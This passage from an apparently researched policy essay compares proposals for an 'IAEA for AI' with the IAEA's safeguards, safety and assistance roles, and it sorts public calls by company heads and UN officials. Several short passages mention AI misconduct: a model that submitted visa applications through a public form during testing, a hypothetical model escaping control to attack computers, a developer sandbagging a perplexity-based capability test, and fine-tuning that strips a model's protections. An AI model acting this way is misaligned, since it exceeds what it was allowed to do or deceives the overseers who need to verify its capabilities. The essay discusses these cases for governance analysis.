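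The mission also rests on a different kind of consent, an invitation from Ukraine. In practice the team needs Russia's cooperation as well, because Russian forces control the site. In July 2023 the experts asked to inspect reactor roofs after reports of possible explosives there, and they waited about a month for access. The agency could publicise the delay, but it could not treat it as a breach of a safeguards agreement. An AI agency could likewise have permanent staff inside a data centre who serve only as advisers, so a proposal for "on-site monitors" needs to specify what they would check and who could send them away.

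### Joint testing of AI models

The nearest AI counterpart to the IAEA's work on standards is a network of government institutes that study how to test AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

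Members have run joint tests of AI agents, systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led one exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It aimed to develop better shared testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This groundwork is useful because two institutes that test the same agent differently may reach different results, but it is not a system for approving models.

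In July 2026 the network issued its first best-practice guidance, on automated evaluation, in which software scores a model's answers without a person judging each one. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It resembles an IAEA Safety Guide, but there are no agreed requirements above it. It covers how to run a test well but doesn't define what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

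Governments join the network by choice and keep their own priorities. According to NIST (2026), the US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, intends to keep advocating for American interests in the group. The network also does not require companies to hand over their models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the US government's own tests of models' hacking abilities are voluntary under the framework the White House completed in August 2026.

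The institutes mostly test models, while OSART reviewers study the organisation that runs the plant. A model may pass every test even though its developer ignores staff warnings or accidentally leaves a test system connected to the internet.

### Reporting AI incidents

Incident reporting has moved closer to an obligation. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo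 and Fried, 2026) notes that the task force did not explain in its statement how it would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face.

The European Union's AI Act and a California statute also require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Like the American directive, these laws cover what companies must report to governments. The Early Notification Convention requires governments to notify other governments, and AI has no equivalent treaty. If a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad, the developer's government would have no comparable treaty duty to warn the countries at risk.

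### The companies' standards body

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027.

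The AI companies' planned standards body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, but the resemblance is limited so far. American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal commission supervises its work. No law would require AI developers to join the new body. The companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they are now going ahead without federal oversight and that the body's enforcement powers remain unspecified.

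The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also support independent evaluators who work inside companies and examine their safety practices, according to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. This would be the closest match to an OSART mission, because the evaluators would look at how a company operates as well as what its model can do. The founders have not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others.

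Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for rules but objects to who would write them. The planned membership partly supports his objection. The authority would decide which models count as "frontier" models, and it is not expected to assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. By contrast, committees of national experts draw up the IAEA's standards. Industry self-review can still be useful. Nuclear operators founded their own association in 1989, after Chernobyl had shown that one company's accident could damage all the others. But national regulators oversee these operators and can close a plant whatever other operators think of it.

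A separate White House accord also relies on consent. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would break a public promise without breaking the law.

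Three bills before the US Congress would add legal force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up compulsory evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations. None has passed. If one did, it would give the United States something like a national nuclear regulator for AI, which could order a company to follow an outside reviewer's recommendation, but it would not give an international agency the right to enter an American company.

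## Assistance: sharing technology in return for restraint

The assistance function covers who gets the technology and on what terms. A health ministry may want radiotherapy machines, a university may want training for its physicists, and a government may want a whole power station. In the nuclear field, recipients usually have to promise not to build weapons and accept inspections to check that they comply. A supplier can stop deliveries if a recipient breaks its promise, but this hurts only a recipient that still needs what the supplier provides.

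### The treaty bargain

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which creates the duty to accept safeguards, also restricts suppliers. No member may provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

Article IV sets out what these states get in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided the state keeps its promise about weapons. Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing countries. (A further part of the bargain, the nuclear powers' undertaking in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, has nothing to do with assistance.)

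The commitment to restraint is more precise than the commitment to assistance. Inspectors can check whether a state has accounted for its plutonium, but "fullest possible" specifies no quantity, supplier or date, and no member can use it to claim a particular reactor. Members also disagree about what the right covers. Iran has long argued that it includes uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

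Suppliers later required more than the treaty did. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help (Nicholas Miller, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, 2017). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992. In 2008 it made an exception for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India could now buy foreign reactors and fuel for its civilian plants while keeping its nuclear weapons. States that had renounced nuclear weapons to get this trade had some reason to feel that they had given up more than they needed to.

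### How the IAEA gives help

Most nuclear trade takes place directly between countries. The IAEA provides its own help through its technical cooperation programme, which runs in two-year cycles. A government first agrees with the agency on its priorities for the next five years or so, such as cancer care or managing groundwater. It then submits project ideas through a national liaison officer, and agency staff help turn the ones they consider sound into full designs with budgets and expected results. A committee of the Board of Governors examines the whole programme in November, and the Board approves it.

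The recipient signs a standard agreement containing the promises on peaceful use, safety and safeguards that the Statute requires in return for the agency's help. The recipient does not have to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which never joined, regularly receives projects.

Contributions to the agency's Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary, but the agency calculates each member's share of the target. If the fund cannot cover an approved project, the project waits until a donor comes forward. Recipients contribute 5 per cent of the cost of their national projects. The agency mostly supplies equipment, expert visits, fellowships and courses, which are harder than cash to divert to other uses.

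### Withholding help from Iran and Syria

The IAEA Statute forbids the agency from making its help subject to political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. This limits the Board's freedom to use projects as rewards or punishments.

In November 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with eight projects. One was for safety advice on a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, a type well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. The Board approved only the other seven. Iran could argue that safety advice protects people whatever the reactor is for, while critics on the Board could reply that a safer reactor would produce just as much plutonium.

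A month later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions on Iran. The resolution limited the IAEA's technical cooperation there to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, with an exception for some work on light-water reactors. The agency's staff then reviewed the 55 projects in which Iran was taking part, alone or with other countries. On 8 March 2007 the Board agreed to halt 22 of them, fully or in part.

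The cut had little visible effect on enrichment. By November 2007 Iran had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Iran had obtained their design from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so it did not depend on the agency's courses and expert visits to run them.

Syria's case in 2008 shows how much the Board had relied on the Security Council. The agency was investigating a building in the Syrian desert that Israel had bombed the year before and that the United States said was a secret reactor. During the investigation, Syria asked the agency for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power station. The United States and several allies objected, but Director General Mohamed ElBaradei argued that the agency could not deny a member its rights over an unproven suspicion. The Board let the project go ahead.

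### Evidence that help can spread weapons

The treaty bargain assumes that sharing civilian technology does not itself make weapons much more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". The pattern held even for help that suppliers tend to regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

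India, one of his two case studies, shows how this can happen. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised both governments that it would use their help peacefully, but it used the reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but by then India had the reactor, the plutonium and the trained staff.

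It is harder to show that the help caused the weapons programmes, because governments do not distribute nuclear technology at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses the same agreements to study why suppliers offer help. It found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guides them, and strong support for Fuhrmann's own explanation, that they pursue strategic aims. A dangerous neighbour may therefore prompt a country's friends to offer it nuclear help and also make the country want a bomb. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign agreements to prepare for one. Researchers can control for rivalries and alliances, but not for a secret intention. Fuhrmann's data show that help and weapons programmes tend to go together, but not how many recipients would have stayed away from the bomb if suppliers had refused them.

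In a later book, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann examined American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. All three recipients pursued nuclear weapons at some point, but none is known to have built one. These cases are more consistent with the claim that assistance encourages states to pursue nuclear weapons than with the claim that it helps them succeed.

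Agreements between countries leave out the IAEA's programme, which Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel and includes the steps that can yield material for a bomb. This narrower result makes sense because a radiotherapy project, for example, does not teach a state how to enrich uranium.

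The problem of cause and effect is at least as serious here, because recipients choose what to request. A government that has secretly decided to seek a bomb has an obvious motive to ask for training in the fuel cycle. Still, the finding supports close scrutiny of such requests whichever explanation is right. If the help contributes to weapons programmes, the agency should be slow to give it, and if the intention comes first, the request is a warning sign of that intention.

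Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig also published a book that year linking proliferation to what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology (for extracting plutonium from used fuel) or bomb designs. If most of the danger lies in those few transfers, suppliers can withhold them and go on training scientists, but not if Fuhrmann is right that ordinary help is dangerous too.

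Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear help may often hamper the growth of a developing country's ability to build weapons. His case is Yugoslavia, which considered nuclear weapons and later built a nuclear power station, but never made a serious attempt at a bomb.

### Power stations and the fuel they need

Miller studied power reactors, a more specific form of civilian technology. He accepts that they make a bomb technically easier to build, because they bring trained engineers and produce plutonium. But he argues that their political effects can offset this, because reactors also attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and give suppliers something to cut off.

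His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one entry for each country in each year. Countries with an operating power reactor started a weapons programme in 0.17 per cent of their country-years, and countries without one did so in 0.25 per cent. If reactors under construction are counted too, countries with a reactor have the higher rate, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.20 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The data include only about 15 new weapons programmes, and about four of those began in countries with a reactor running or under construction.

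Miller then used regressions to allow for differences in wealth, industry, type of government and security threats. In seven of his nine models, the estimate pointed towards fewer weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy, but none of the nine estimates could be distinguished from zero at the 95 per cent confidence level. In one model, which counts reactors under construction and controls for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a programme were 40 per cent higher with nuclear energy. That would raise a country's chance of starting a programme in a given year from one in 500 to about one in 360. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

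With so few events, the regressions could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges, so they are better evidence against a large effect than for no effect. They also leave out research reactors, including the one that made India's plutonium. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor, so he and Miller are often measuring different things. Both could be right, since research reactors and training may make a bomb easier to build, while a large power station leaves its owner more exposed to outside pressure.

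The evidence for that exposure is mixed. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. For countries with power reactors, analysts underestimated the programme in 15 per cent of assessments and overestimated it in 48 per cent. For the others, they underestimated it in 52 per cent and overestimated it in 15 per cent. The share they got right was similar, at a little over a third for countries with reactors and exactly a third for the others. Reactors made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because officials choose what to declassify.

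Among countries pursuing nuclear weapons, those with power reactors faced American sanctions over their weapons programmes in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for those without.

Taiwan shows why the threat of sanctions can work. It started a weapons programme and then a nuclear energy programme, which ran on American fuel. Most officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Fuel was only part of the reason, since both also relied on the United States for their defence. Miller describes his examples as easy cases for his argument.

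Light-water reactors, the most common kind, need regular deliveries of enriched fuel, and only twelve countries were making their fuel rods when Miller wrote. Cutting off fuel deliveries would have affected Taiwan's power supply. Iran lost 22 assistance projects in 2007 but could keep running its centrifuges.

### What an AI agency could share

Law and Ho's article on the dual mandate starts from the similarity between today's hopes and fears about AI and earlier ones about nuclear technology. It cites Fuhrmann as well as Brown and Kaplow, and points to World Bank and UN work on bringing digital technology to poorer countries. This combination is the right place to begin, because an AI agency with a dual mandate would have a real shortage of technology to relieve in those countries but could also spread the abilities it was supposed to control.

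The shortage is mainly of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models need. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China about 15 per cent. Many governments would therefore have a reason to join an agency that offered them access to computing power. But their restraint would make little difference at first, because a country without large data centres cannot train the most advanced models anyway. The United States and China, whose restraint would matter most, need the agency's help least.

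What the agency could learn from the nuclear record also depends on what it would share.

| Form of help | Can the supplier take it back? | Extra work for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Only if the holder cooperates, though the supplier can stop new deliveries | High: the location and use of every chip |
| Cloud access | Yes, except for results that users have already copied | Moderate: users and their activity at known sites |
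| Model weights | No | Very high: copies that nobody can count |
| Training for people | No | Low: there is nothing to count |
| Money | Only what the recipient has not spent | Depends on what the recipient buys |

Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear equipment. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed offering states access to them as an incentive to accept controls. A supplier that falls out with a recipient can refuse new chips, spare parts and technical support. The old chips still work, but they lose value as better ones appear, so the pressure grows over several years. Each delivery also gives inspectors more to track. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips. An agency that distributed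 chips would have to keep its own deliveries off the black market.

Gomes proposes to reduce this problem with hardware that can report what software a chip is running or prove where the chip is. Such features could eventually let a supplier limit or disable a chip remotely, which no supplier can do to a research reactor. They would not help with the many chips already in use without them, and a recipient might reasonably object to computers that a foreign body could turn off.

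With cloud access, the recipient uses the computers but the supplier keeps them. The same would be true of a cluster shared by several countries, as in the Bridgetown summit's computing pools. The operator can close a single user's account within minutes or shut down the whole cluster. The recipient therefore depends on continued supply, as it would with reactor fuel. Inspection is also easier, because the chips stay in a few known buildings and the operator can record who uses them, for how long and how intensively. Inspectors would still need a way to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones without reading every user's private data.

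If a government trains a model on the cluster and copies it to its own machines, the operator cannot recover the model by closing the account. An agency might therefore let members use finished models on its computers but control downloads of any models they train there. This arrangement would make recipients less independent, because their hospitals and ministries would send data to machines outside their control, and whoever ran the cluster could cut them off in a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

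Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A licence may forbid certain uses, and the supplier may withhold the next version, but neither removes the copies that already exist. An inspector who found one copy and watched its owner delete it could not know whether there was another. Recipients can also change the model, and Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's protections in minutes.

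Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI is intangible and therefore difficult, if not impossible, to contain, particularly as open-source AI spreads. The argument is convincing for published weights but much weaker for chips and data centres, which are physical. An agency could share access to chips and data centres without sharing weights.

Gomes points out that withholding weights also has drawbacks. Smaller models can run on ordinary servers, and for many poorer countries they are among the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in their place, users may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services or suppliers in countries with looser rules. Gomes argues that subsidised, monitored cloud access would make more of this activity auditable. It would not stop people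 determined to avoid oversight.

Training engineers, officials and others is also irreversible, and Fuhrmann's results are a reason not to assume that it is harmless. However, the risk depends on the subject. A course on using AI to read X-rays gives a state little help in building dangerous systems, whereas a fellowship at a laboratory that trains the largest models might give it a great deal. Inspectors can't check skills against an inventory, so any screening has to happen before the training begins, as it does for the IAEA's fuel-cycle projects.

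A donor can pay a grant in instalments and withhold the next one, but it usually cannot recover what the recipient has already spent. Grants create work for auditors, and for inspectors only if the recipient buys chips or computing time. Even a recipient that spends a grant as agreed can use it to free up money elsewhere. If an agency pays for a country's medical AI system, the government can spend its own health technology budget on a military data centre, and the grant's accounts will still be in order.

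## Public calls by company heads and officials, sorted by function

Because the IAEA has several jobs, a speaker who asks for an "IAEA for AI" has not yet said what the new body would do. To sort such calls, it helps to ignore the label and ask four questions:

- What would the body do?
- To whom would it do it?
- Whose consent would it need?
- What would follow a bad finding?

The answer to the first question determines a call's function. Checking whether a specific promise is kept counts as safeguards, setting or reviewing safety standards counts as safety, and supplying computing power, training or money counts as assistance. A call is mixed if it asks for more than one of these, and unspecified if it does not say what the body would do.

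The other three answers need a separate note, because a designer can attach any form of consent or penalty to any function. An agency's name may not match its function either. An "AI safety agency" that counted chips under a treaty would be doing safeguards work, and it would be doing safety work only if it did something like send advisers on request. Words such as "oversight" and "regulation" don't identify the function, since they could describe an inspector, an adviser or a licensing office.

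The same rule applies to the detailed designs that scholars have drafted. Public remarks are much shorter, and many answer none of the four questions. It is fair to code those remarks as "unspecified", and the code is not a criticism, since a speaker with a few minutes at a summit may leave out inspections without being confused about them.

### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

The best-known call, and one of the most detailed, is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published it on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman's Senate testimony. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems far more capable than people at most tasks. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and listed what this authority could do.

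The proposed agency could "inspect systems", which fits either safeguards or safety because the founders did not say what the inspectors would look for. It could also "require audits", which also fits either function. Auditors might compare a company's declared computing with its records, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, or they might review its testing procedures.

The next power, to "test for compliance with safety standards", is more clearly safety work, because testers would judge whether a system is safe enough. The IAEA normally needs an invitation to do that.

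The authority could then restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. National regulators can place similar limits on nuclear power stations, but the IAEA cannot. Finally, the authority could set levels of security, presumably to stop thieves from copying a model. Governments set the security rules for their own nuclear sites, and the IAEA publishes guidance and sends advisers on request.

The proposal is therefore mostly about safety, but it gives the authority the powers of a safeguards inspectorate, plus a national regulator's power to restrict operations. Developers above the threshold would be "subject to" the authority, so they could not refuse a visit. States have given nuclear inspectors similar standing consent, but only to check that material is where it should be. They have never let a foreign body decide whether their power stations are safe enough to run.

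There is a serious argument for going further with AI. Most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the country that licensed the reactor and its neighbours, whereas the founders were worried about existential risk, a threat to humanity as a whole. If one developer's carelessness could create such a threat, other countries have as much reason to check its safety as to check for a secret bomb. But a government would have to accept that argument before it gave up control over its leading companies, and the founders did not explain how to persuade it.

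Two other parts of the proposal are closer to safeguards. The founders suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which outsiders can measure. They also suggested that developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Such a limit would be a promise that developers could break, although the founders did not say how to measure growth in capability.

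They proposed that companies first voluntarily adopt elements of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put them into law. They did not say how to get from national law to an international authority, which is the hardest step, or whether that authority could enter a military laboratory. They were more careful to limit the agency to existential risk. Countries would decide what an AI may say, and projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

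Coverage of the proposal did not clarify the choice of function. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* described the IAEA as an agency created to manage the safe use of nuclear power, after scientists called for controls to avoid a nuclear war. That description combines a safety function with a safeguards motive.

### Altman's calls in 2026

Altman made the comparison again on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said the world might need something like an IAEA for international coordination of AI, and that such a body would especially need to respond rapidly as circumstances change.

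Coordination is not one of the IAEA's three functions. A body could coordinate by hosting meetings, running a hotline or inspecting data centres. The IAEA's nearest equivalent to rapid response is its emergency centre, which passes on accident warnings and can arrange help for a country that asks. The agency's safeguards have changed slowly. The Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

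Outlook India's headline called the proposed body a "global AI regulator". Altman said in the same speech that the world urgently needs regulation and safeguards, using "safeguards" in the everyday sense. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, reports that the new organisation would coordinate those efforts. Neither report quotes him as giving it any power to regulate, and the remark is too short to code.

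By September, OpenAI was more specific about standards and said less about an agency. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, and a mechanism to align national and international standards. According to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026), the company wants the United States to lead this work, which would also cover AI systems that improve themselves without human help.

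Altman took these ideas to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

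Nearly all of this is safety work. The closest it comes to safeguards is "verify compliance," but Altman was talking about countries checking compliance with technical standards, and Stanciuc's account mentions no agency or right of access. Suppose the United States certified that an American model met the common standard. China could accept the certificate, ask to see the test results or demand to run the tests itself. Each would count as verifying compliance, though some are much more intrusive than others.

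The binding part of OpenAI's 2023 proposal had thus moved to national law, and the international part had become shared standards. The companies' own standards body was also being built. This may be a retreat from the idea of an international authority, but it also fits the order of steps in the 2023 proposal, in which countries act before any agency does. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had similarly compared safety standards agreed among the leading developers to building codes and fire standards. Those codes save lives partly because local law, not an agreement among builders, lets a local inspector close an unsafe building.

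In October, news emerged that Altman had described to staff three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". This resembles a thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone uses an AI system to destroy the world's GPUs so that nobody can build a more dangerous one. A firm that did this would not need inspectors or anyone's consent. The Information lists the IAEA among the article's keywords, but that isn't enough to tell which function anyone had in mind. Altman was describing options to his employees, not asking governments to adopt one.

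### The November 2026 call for limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) sets out the two principles behind it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards (model protections, in the terms used here) before passing each threshold.

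This is nearer to nuclear safeguards than anything Altman had proposed earlier in the year, because a developer that promised to stay below a limit could break its promise. Altman and Brockman also suggested a way to measure capability. They favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and notes the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the score is:

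**perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)**

If the model gave one word a probability of one half and the next one eighth, their product is one sixteenth. The square root of that is one quarter, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

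An inspector could use such a number, but it is easier to manipulate than the weight of a can of plutonium. A developer could make its model spread its probabilities more evenly during the test, which would worsen the score without making the model less capable. The inspector would therefore need access to the model itself, not only the developer's results. The test passages would have to stay secret, since a model trained on them would predict them too well. Developers would also have to use the same passages and count words in the same way for their scores to be comparable.

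Even an honest score does not reflect how many copies of a model a company runs or what tools it gives the model. The scale also has no obvious point that marks human ability, because even quite old language models predict the next word better than people do. OpenAI's first threshold would instead depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Deciding that takes the kind of judgement that safety reviewers make.

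The call therefore combines limits that resemble safeguards with a safety review for passing them. Companies would make the promise, however, whereas states make the promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it or what would happen to one that did not. These gaps matter because Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules so that careful developers would not fall behind. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If nobody checked the promise, a company in that position would have little protection against a rival that ignored it.

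### Guterres and the UN advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked the IAEA's combination of solid expertise and some, though limited, regulatory functions. He added that only member states could create such a body. He did not say which regulatory functions he meant, and he could have meant either safeguards or safety standards, so the remark is too short to classify by function.

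A month later Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He had evidently not settled on one model, since the aviation organisation sets standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines, while the climate panel reviews research and carries out no inspections.

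He gave the question to a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and a small office in the UN Secretariat, but it did not recommend an agency. The training network and the fund are assistance, and the standards exchange is a modest form of safety work. The panel and the dialogue would help governments understand and discuss AI, which fits none of the three functions.

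The advisers wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider adding safeguards, through an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. This is among the clearest treatments by any official body, because it separates the softer functions from the coercive ones. But the advisers did not say how serious the risks would have to be, or who would decide. A treaty and an inspectorate take years to build, so if states start planning only once the danger is obvious, the institution may come too late.

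The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in 2025. By September 2026, Guterres was warning that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). A week later he told the General Assembly that the main threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, rather than the technology itself, according to Moyo's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (2026). He was appealing for cooperation both times, and did not tie either appeal to a particular body.

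Guterres was more specific on 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked member states to develop such a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

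The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments "acted to hold their makers to account".

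Both speeches describe the safety function. Near-miss reports and common baselines are ordinary tools for preventing accidents, and Guterres compared AI with nuclear energy, not with nuclear weapons. Experts can also "verify risks", such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, even if no state has made a promise that could be verified. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) uses "safeguards" to mean protections in general, not inspections of states.

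Guterres's comparison is weakest for nuclear energy. National regulators hold power station operators to account, but the main nuclear liability treaties make the operator pay for an accident and largely shield the company that built the reactor from claims. An AI framework on that model could put most of the responsibility on the hospital or bank that uses a system, whereas Guterres wanted the companies that build it to be held accountable. He also did not say who would carry out the independent oversight or whether a government could refuse it.

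### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Participants at the Bridgetown summit urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries access to a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. The summit's formal document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua.

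The investment and the GPU pools are assistance. The other half of the package, human control, remains unspecified because a body could pursue that goal by inspecting developers, writing standards or funding research.

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this package would help one group and restrain another. Poorer countries would receive computing power, while the restraint would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. Xinhua's report does not mention any promise a country would have to make before using a regional pool, and closing the pools would put no pressure on the developers whose models the summit wanted to keep under control.

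### A candidate's comparison with nuclear weapons

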